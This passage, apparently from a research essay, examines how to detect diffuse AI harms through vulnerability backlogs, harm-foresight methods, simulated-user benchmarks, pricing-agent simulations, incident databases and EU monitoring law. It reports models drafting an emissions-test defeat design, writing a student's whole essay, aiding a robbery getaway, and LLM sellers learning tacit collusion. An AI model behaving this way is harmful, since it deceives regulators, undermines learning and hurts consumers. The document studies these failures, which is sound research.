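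*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI scores higher on several measures of novelty and receives more citations, although the benefit depends on how scientists use it. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' less favourable findings, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still belong to a crowded field. The result is also a correlation, which may arise because abler or better-funded scientists adopt AI more.

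A tool with a known release date would allow a better test. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of some proteins much more reliably than others. Researchers could check whether biologists devoted a smaller share of their work to the proteins it predicts poorly after its release than before.

### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

Software security is a current example of congestion. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find flaws that attackers could exploit. Many of these flaws are in open-source software, whose maintainers have to check each report and write a fix.

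*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) described Glasswing's results after seven months, based on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276. Of these, maintainers had fixed 217, Anthropic had reported another 4,866, and 193 had not yet been reported.

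These counts add up, but two of the article's percentages are wrong. It gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of all findings. It also gives the 217 fixes as less than 0.5% of all findings, but they are 0.57%. More importantly, the dashboard that accompanies the ledger shows a higher number of fixes (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
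|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 217 are entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Glasswing*). Neither number should be divided by 37,966, because most of those candidates are unchecked and some will turn out not to be flaws. The fairest measure is probably the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, which is 12%.

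The backlog of reported flaws without a patch has still tripled since May 22, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by that date and maintainers had patched 97. Since then, Anthropic has reported about 21 more a day, and maintainers have patched about three a day. Some of the backlog is ordinary delay, because software makers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that 4,613 of the 7,349 ledger entries had appeared since its previous count in September.

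At first, Anthropic could report findings only as fast as people could check them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a scanner that projects can choose to use. The maintainers of those projects check the findings themselves, so the work shifts to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, Poireault reports. The dashboard's rate of 94.2% confirmed findings excludes reports that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because there were so many.

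AI could also help write the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two mid-2026 models on six serious vulnerabilities and found that they rarely produced a complete fix without changing how the software behaved. But six deliberately difficult cases are weak evidence of how models handle routine ones, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

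A backlog of reports is a hazard, but does not by itself show that anyone has been harmed. The flaws would exist without AI, and maintainers would not know about them. Harm occurs if attackers exploit a flaw while its report is waiting, or if the number of reports delays a more urgent one from somebody else. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and is a severe critic of the project, attributes the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two. The figures show that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but do not yet show that software users are worse off.

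### What has to be in place beforehand

To find out whether the flood delays other reports, maintainers could record when each report arrives, who sent it and when they decide on it. Projects join Anthropic's scanner on different dates, so researchers could measure how much the waiting time for other people's reports changes after a project joins, then subtract the change over the same period at projects that have not joined yet. Overload might make a project either more or less likely to join, so the comparison would be more reliable if Anthropic admitted willing projects in random order.

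That plan needs a dated change, uneven adoption and records from before the change. People most often neglect the records, which can't be collected afterwards. The study of petrol stations was possible because German stations have to report their prices to a public authority, which had been collecting them before the software spread. Even then, Assad and colleagues had to guess when each station adopted the software, because no one had to disclose it. The Freelancer.com study also depended on existing records, in this case click records the company had kept for its own reasons.

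Developers control the other two conditions more than they may realise. If a company introduces a new feature city by city, in random order, researchers can compare cities that have it with cities that don't yet. This delays the full release by a few months, but releasing the feature everywhere on the same day would leave no comparison. The company would also have to measure outcomes for everyone in the market, including people who never use the product. This is much harder for general-purpose models, because they improve every few months and people use them for almost everything. Researchers can then date the introduction of one feature or one firm's purchase, but not the introduction of AI as a whole.

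## Can indirect harms be simulated before release?

Researchers can simulate some indirect harms before release, but the results are more convincing for AI systems that react to each other than for people who react to AI. A simulated market can use the same kind of pricing software that firms would use, but simulated users are language models playing people, and comparisons with real people show that they tend to be too polite and cooperative. Still, a developer might learn of a harm from a simulation in time to act, whereas researchers could begin the studies of fuel prices and job applications only after a market had changed.

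### Predicting what advice will lead to

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, had language models work out the consequences of an answer and then revise it. One of their prompts is based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and reduced their emissions only while being tested. The head of a car engineering team explains that new vehicles meet emission standards only under controlled conditions, and asks for help designing software that recognises a test and adjusts the engine. The method has five steps:

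1. A model drafts an answer. Here it offered a step-by-step design.
2. A model lists events that could follow from the draft, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years. In this case, authorities investigate the software and a public outcry follows.
3. The search stops at a set depth, or when all the new events are unlikely. The program keeps the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity.
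4. For each of these events, a model names the groups it would affect and describes their likely concerns. For this prompt, the groups might include car owners and people with asthma.
5. The first model rewrites its answer using this feedback. It now strongly advised against manipulating the tests and explained why.

The researchers left out names and dates so that the model would not simply reproduce the scandal from its training data. But few other scandals involve software that detects an emissions test, and a model trained on years of news has probably been trained on many reports of this one. A simulator that predicted a scandal after every request would also have been right in this case. The request also asks for help with a deception, so an ordinary safety test could have caught the first answer without predicting its consequences.

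A broader test used 100 prompts, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm in areas such as education, work and relationships. A language model drafted possible long-term consequences of each prompt, and human annotators checked whether these led to a plausible harm before giving the prompt its final label. Sun and colleagues report that their method improved results on this set by more than 20%. This suggests that models miss some harms only because they haven't been prompted to reason several steps ahead. The result provides little evidence about harms that no language model would predict, since those are unlikely to appear in scenarios that a language model wrote.

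On three existing safety benchmarks, the method's answers also beat those of the strongest alternative more than 70% of the time on average, with GPT-4o as the judge. But many of those benchmarks' prompts are openly harmful requests, which a model can answer well without much foresight.

Predicting a harm does not guarantee a better answer either. In one case, a user planning to rob a convenience store asked how long his cousin, the driver, should wait for him. The simulated feedback correctly covered the police and local residents. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider but also recommended that the cousin wait as briefly as possible.

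Of the errors Sun and colleagues classified in their event chains, 71.6% were failures of cause and effect, where one event would not plausibly lead to the next. Even a chain without such errors becomes less likely as it gets longer. If each of five events has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 33% chance of happening. The method does not calculate these probabilities, a limitation Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

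A further difficulty with emergent harms is that the simulated chain of consequences starts from a single answer. The most likely consequence of one good cover letter is an interview. To find the harm to the job market, the simulator would have to consider what happens when every applicant has such a letter. A developer could easily prompt it to do this, and a model trained on Spence's work on signalling might well give the right answer. It would be much less likely to predict correctly how many newcomers would lose work, or how quickly employers would find another way to judge them.

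### Conversations with simulated users

In October 2026, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions launched ImpactBench, which uses a language model to play the user. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, it has 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour recognisable in a transcript. Of these behaviours, 460 are good, such as recommending professional mental health support, and 349 are bad, such as making value judgments on the user's behalf. For each metric, a model writes three situations and adapts each to a teenager and an adult, which gives six conversations with each of ten AI models, or 48,540 in all.

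*Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated student, stressed about an essay, asks a model for help. The student has a hidden goal of pushing the model into the bad behaviour being tested, and raises certain points at set moments so that every model faces the same pressure. Another language model then reads the transcript and judges whether the behaviour occurred. One model at first encouraged the student to come up with ideas, but soon wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in". A test that looked only at the first reply would have missed this failure.

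In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found that models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that looked for it, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of those that looked for it. Models did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. Scores for avoiding harm differed by up to 38.6 percentage points between models, compared with up to 15.9 for helpfulness.

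The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% does not necessarily mean that the models did more harm than good, or even that they often behaved badly. The judge checks whether a behaviour appears anywhere in a conversation. If one instance is enough and each conversation has ten replies, a good behaviour that appears in 11% of replies would pass in about 69% of conversations, while a bad behaviour that appears in only 6% of replies would be absent from just 54%.

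These scores describe what models do under deliberate pressure. MIT Media Lab states that they do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure its effects on users. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. Yet when Kirk and colleagues gave people a warmer or cooler chatbot for a month, the chatbot's warmth had almost no effect on their emotional health. Researchers would need trials like that one to learn which of the 809 behaviours harm people.

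The project's own checks mostly concern the quality of the test. Experts considered 81.4% of a sample of conversations realistic. An outside panel gave 297 ratings covering 18 of the metrics, and the majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. This corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.667, which means agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The experts also disagreed with each other, on some metrics a great deal, so not all of the shortfall comes from errors by the judge.

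ImpactBench therefore improves on single-answer tests by detecting behaviour that develops over a conversation, but it still tests one hazard at a time. People had to think of each behaviour in advance. Each conversation also involves only one user and one model, so the benchmark cannot detect a harm that appears only when thousands of students submit similar essays.

Another benchmark, SecRiskBench, tests for first-order harm, despite its name. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, use "secondary risks" to mean harmful content in an answer that otherwise does what a harmless prompt asked. For example, someone asks how to free up disk space and gets useful advice followed by a command that could destroy their files. This harm is first-order because a careful reader could find it in the answer.

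The benchmark has 650 harmless prompts in eight categories, each paired with an example of a risky response. Language models generated both, and three people reviewed a sample of 200 pairs, of which 93.5% met all the criteria. Chen and colleagues also built a program that keeps rewording a harmless prompt until a model adds something harmful. With GPT-4o, the program produced harmful answers that went beyond the request 67.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% for random sampling. The higher figure shows that natural-sounding prompts can cause the problem, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary conversations.

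### Do simulated users behave like people?

The most thorough comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and an AI agent tries to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models in the customer role with 451 people, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent.

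They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six comparisons. Four cover behaviour, such as how users share information and how they react to errors. The other two cover how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. For each measure of behaviour, the score is twice the smaller of the human and simulator values, divided by their sum, as a percentage. If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of their messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the simulator would score 2 × 5 / 25, or 40%, on that measure.

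The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach instead of objecting as people would. Both habits made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. Simulated customers also rated the agent more generously, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

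Smaller comparisons also found that simulated users differ from real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that simulated users are often too wordy and polite, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found both similarities and significant differences.

The behaviours missing from the simulator may matter most for indirect harm. A simulated customer who never gets frustrated cannot show which customers would give up on a refund they were owed. The human participants were also paid to play a part, so someone actually stranded at an airport may differ from the simulator even more than they did.

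ImpactBench largely avoids the problem of easy users, since its simulated users are hostile by design. Experts judged that 70.9% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. But this makes the mix of users unrealistically hostile, so a developer would still have to look at real conversations to find out how many people a behaviour would affect.

Researchers can also test whether scores from simulated conversations predict how real people respond to a system. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counts human-like behaviours in conversations with simulated users. To check the measure, the researchers had 1,101 people talk to either a very human-like system or a much less human-like one, then compared the two groups' perceptions. This is a better check than asking experts whether a transcript looks realistic,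 although perceiving a chatbot as human-like is not itself a harm.

### Sellers that learn not to compete

Simulations of pricing software use actual AI agents as the sellers. Only the customers are simulated, by a formula that makes them buy less from a seller who charges more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two sellers choose repeatedly among 15 prices. Each seller used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation. A situation here is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time, so the table has 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. After each round, the seller updates one entry:

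new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight a new result gets, and δ sets the weight of future profit. The sellers pick prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimated value. They have no instructions to cooperate and cannot communicate.

The sellers learned to charge high prices anyway. Their profits reached 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

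Suppose each seller earns 10 a day when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low one. A seller who undercuts its rival earns 15 for a day, a gain of 5. If two days of low prices follow, it loses 4 on each, so undercutting loses money overall. To test whether this kind of punishment keeps prices high, Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory, which makes punishment impossible, and prices fell close to the competitive level. Making the sellers give much less weight to future profits also removed most of the extra profit.

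The main doubt was how slowly the sellers learned. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. They began raising prices much earlier, but a firm would be unlikely to wait even a few years for its software to learn.

Language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two sellers based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. They instructed each seller to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or that the rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

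Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability. Another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to considerably higher prices and total profits close to a monopolist's. Someone checking the first version for signs of price-fixing would find only an ordinary business goal.

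Fish and colleagues also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human managers. They reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The seller then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that concern about price wars helps keep prices up. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports related behaviour in markets with several products, where language-model agents divided the market between them.

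Real competitors are less alike than two copies of GPT-4. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, most of which used the openly available model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" sellers to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
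| Two, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually weakened the effect, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. The results with Q-learning sellers seem to conflict with those of Fish and colleagues, who found that prices stayed high when firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Differences in pricing software may therefore protect customers in some markets but not others.

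The way a firm connects a model to its market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical products. In such a market, most standard pricing algorithms compete until prices are close to cost. Language models could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When they saw a summary and every 25 rounds chose a range of prices with a probability for each, competition pushed prices down. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine more than the model and its instructions.

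These experiments are the best evidence that simulation can reveal an emergent harm before release. An auditor could find nothing wrong with a seller's price in any single round, and a test with only one seller would show no cooperation. A vendor could run such experiments before selling its software, using the planned set-up and several likely rivals.

It is less certain how well the simulations match real markets. Margins at German petrol stations followed a pattern consistent with the simulations, but the study of those stations could not show whether the pricing software had learned to punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though these firms may differ from others in many ways. Keppo and colleagues say that firms started using language models to set prices too recently for there to be large-scale public data.

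### From a few sellers to a society

The harm from the letter-writing tool would be much harder to simulate than the harm from pricing software, because it depends on how human employers react. A developer could have language models play 1,000 employers and check whether they stop relying on letters. The usual objection is that these simulated employers would share the blind spots of the tool they are supposed to test.

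The objection is only partly right. Models sometimes overlook consequences they could predict if asked, and simulation can help with that. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and predicted their consequences, and its revised answers still usually beat the alternatives. But the judge was GPT-4o, a closely related model, which may miss what GPT-4o-mini leaves out. If neither model has learned how employers would respond, asking more questions will not help.

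Adding more simulated people will not help much either. If n simulated employers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent employers. With 1,000 simulated employers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent employers. Using models from different companies may lower the correlation, but Kim and colleagues found that they still often make the same mistakes.

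Real data can supply information the language model lacks. Galdin and Silbert, for instance, built their simulated job market on real hiring records. Their simulation still rests on assumptions about how employers behave, but readers can see those assumptions and change them. If a language model simulated the employers, similar assumptions might be hidden in its training.

A fair test of such a simulator would have it predict the effects of many products before launch, including products that turn out to be harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new features harm a market, and a simulator flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Of its 114 alarms, 16 would be right. That is too few to justify blocking a release on an alarm alone, but a developer could use the alarms to choose which 114 markets to start measuring before launch.

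## Can incident reports and legal monitoring duties catch diffuse harm?

Incident reports can catch harms that have an identifiable victim and a suspected cause, but they miss most diffuse harm. Most legal monitoring duties miss it too, because they apply only after a serious event. The main exception is a European law that requires the largest online services to look for risks to society before anyone reports a case. The law will cover at least part of ChatGPT from about the start of 2027, but it does not list effects on jobs and skills among those risks.

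### From a news story to a statistic

The best-known public record of harm from AI is the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit launched in November 2020. If a newspaper reports that an employer dismissed someone over a certificate that a letter-writing tool had invented, a reader can submit the article. An editor then checks that it describes harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system, and either opens a new entry or adds the article to an existing one about the same event. The editors have spent years developing guidelines for these decisions as new technologies caused new kinds of harm, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

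Analysts then classify the entries. Many use a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The scheme's definition of AI harm, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, requires an entity that suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, and a direct link to an AI system.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a language model to rate the roughly 1,600 incidents in their tracker from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, but the study behind this claim has not yet been published. Because the scale rates single incidents, it "does not capture diffuse harms that build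 up across many events", such as job losses, according to the same page.

Incident reports largely miss the harm from AI's use of energy and water. This is among the most widely discussed drawbacks of the technology, yet an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Readers can infer almost nothing about the size of the damage from that count, because a data centre uses electricity continuously and there is no event for a journalist to report.

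### What the databases have found

After studying more than 200 entries in detail, Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional:

- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- **Misuse:** a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose, as when criminals use a chatbot to write malware.
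- **Attacks:** somebody tampers with a system and causes it to do harm.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased.
- **Failures of human oversight:** people who should catch the system's errors do not. In Britain, software meant to detect cheating flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.
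- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it.

Integration harm is the closest of the six to second-order harm. In 2016, the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. This is the same kind of congestion that affects software maintainers who check bug reports.

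An ordinary incident report could hardly have uncovered this delay, because someone who waited too long for the police would have had no reason to blame a microphone in another part of the city. A 2024 evaluation revealed it by comparing police work before and after the system was introduced.

Hoffmann also classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. Another 48 had too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. These figures show which harms are reported, not necessarily which are most common. Hoffmann points out that the database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, so integration harm is probably underrepresented. She also excludes harms that seldom appear as separate incidents, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships.

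In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from two databases, all involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. About 60% involved a problem with how someone used the system, and 40% involved malicious use, often a deepfake. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the system.

This finding matters for testing because developers mostly study their own users. But some harm to outsiders is direct rather than second-order, such as the harm to a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found a different pattern, with most incidents harming the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but they classified incidents by hand and the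 earlier study used language models, so the classification method may explain some of the difference.

One of their 41 types of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", does resemble the cover-letter problem. Their example is a flood of poor AI-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submission forms. The harm to writers was diffuse, because each lost one place to send their work, but the editors received all the submissions and could see the number rising. Someone who handles many outputs can sometimes notice a harm that is invisible to each person it affects. Databases might therefore catch more diffuse harm if they collected regular reports from employers, exam boards and software maintainers instead of relying on news coverage.

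### What drug regulators can do with unreliable reports

Incident reports are incomplete and biased, but so are reports of drug side effects, and regulators still learn from those. TIME describes a plan to interpret AI incident reports with techniques from disease surveillance. Drug safety is a useful comparison because its basic calculation is simple.

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to a regulator. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took each drug. Analysts therefore compare drugs with each other, for example to find out whether a new painkiller damages the liver.

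| | Reports of liver injury | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 5% of the reports about the painkiller and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

ratio = (20 / 400) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 5

If the painkiller were like other drugs, analysts would expect about four reports of liver injury instead of 20. As a rule of thumb, analysts often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three such reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Because a signal does not prove that the drug caused the injuries, regulators use it to decide where to carry out a proper study, such as comparing the medical records of patients who took the drug with those of similar patients who did not.

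Missing data also doesn't change the ratio if doctors report the same share of cases for every drug and every side effect. Even if they report only one case in twenty, both percentages stay the same.

An analyst could do the same calculation for a companion chatbot, using mental health crises instead of liver injuries. It would work best for harms that people recognise as events, blame on a particular product and see more often with some products than with others.

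| Harm | Is there a distinct event? | Would the victim suspect AI? | Do products differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a user's files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user has a mental health crisis during long chats | Yes | Often | Probably |
| A shared model rejects an applicant everywhere | Only separate rejections | Rarely | Hard to tell |
| Doctors gradually find fewer growths without AI | No | No | Perhaps |
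| Cover letters stop showing who is able | No | No | Hardly |

The method suits the first two harms but fails for the rest. The ratio compares one product with the others, so it cannot detect an effect they all share. If 5% of the reports about every chatbot mentioned a crisis, each chatbot would have a ratio of about 1, however many people were in crisis. Cover letters are the clearest example of a shared effect, because every good letter-writing tool weakens letters as a signal and switching tools would make no difference.

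Some harms are also too ordinary for anyone to report. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. These are common among older people, so a doctor would have had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. A rejected job applicant likewise has little reason to suspect AI, since most applications fail anyway. Unlike a patient, who at least knows which drugs she took, the applicant does not know which tools her rivals used.

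Even for crises among users, AI products are harder to monitor than drugs because they change so often. Suppose the 400 reports in the table concerned a chatbot that went through eight versions in a year. Each version would average 2.5 crisis reports, fewer than the three that the rule of thumb requires. Combining the versions would provide enough reports but could hide one bad update among seven good ones.

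News coverage distorts the ratio too. If a widely reported death led journalists to write about twice as many crises involving one chatbot, its 20 reports would become 40 and its ratio would rise from 5 to about 9.5, even though the chatbot was no more dangerous. Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting, which would reduce this bias and provide better information about the systems involved, but would still miss harms that nobody experiences as an incident.

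### What European law requires

The European Union has two laws that make companies monitor AI after release. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models. The Digital Services Act regulates online services, and its strictest rules cover those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This is the position in early December 2026:

| Law and target | Who must look | For what | Who sees the results | When |
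|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer | Falling performance, serious incidents | National authorities | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | Systemic risks, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, ChatGPT | OpenAI, then an outside auditor | Listed risks to society | The European Commission, approved researchers and, in edited form, the public | From about January 1, 2027 |

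#### High-risk systems

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, including in employment, education, credit assessment and policing. Developers will have to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their life, and report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 10 if someone has died.

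These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The monitoring and reporting duties fall only on developers of high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

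The legal definition of a serious incident covers events that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious damage to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It leaves out second-order harms such as an applicant getting fewer interviews because employers no longer give weight to letters.

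The developer must also find a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This is difficult when a product slightly raises an existing risk. For example, the chatbot update discussed earlier raises the rate of mental health crises among users from 0.10% to 0.15% a year, so 100 of every 150 crises would have happened without it. With no other information, the chance that the update caused any particular crisis is one in three. A developer could examine all 150 cases honestly, conclude each time that the update was probably not responsible, and overlook the 50 crises it caused.

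Monitoring of performance could reveal more, particularly for hiring. The software that ranks applicants is on the high-risk list, and a vendor that serves many employers has the records needed to count the applicants they all reject. Bommasani and colleagues used such records in their study of pymetrics. But the monitoring is meant to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements, on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and those requirements don't limit how many people a shared model may shut out of every job. The letter-writing tool is probably not high-risk, because it is used by applicants rather than employers.

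#### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and developers that haven't must show in some other way that they meet the law.

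The code requires developers to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. None of these covers changes in a market or profession. Developers must also consider other risks to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which could include diffuse harm. However, the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much older models could write a good cover letter, so that capability does not qualify.

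Hoffmann argues that the risk of harm has so far had little to do with how capable a system is, because many recorded incidents involve simple, single-purpose software. Her evidence suggests that a law aimed at the most advanced models will miss much of the harm that is already happening. That evidence comes from past incidents that journalists chose to report, so it does not show that the most advanced models will stay relatively harmless.

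The people who look for systemic risks work for the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. These requirements should make it harder for a company to ignore internal warnings, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update, but they do not give outsiders the data.

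It is unclear what developers have to report, even when an incident is sudden and obvious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) expresses doubt that the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. The European Commission can also question developers directly. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

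#### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is better suited to diffuse harm because its duties apply even when no incident has occurred. At least once a year, the largest services must assess whether they contribute to listed risks, including harm to elections, media pluralism, public health, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. They must then act on what they find, and an independent auditor checks whether they have met their obligations.

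On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), when the Commission classified it as a very large search engine. OpenAI has four months to comply. PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* puts it in January 2027.

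It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function each month, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, OpenAI's assessment could leave out the long personal conversations in which people become attached to a chatbot or have their delusions confirmed.

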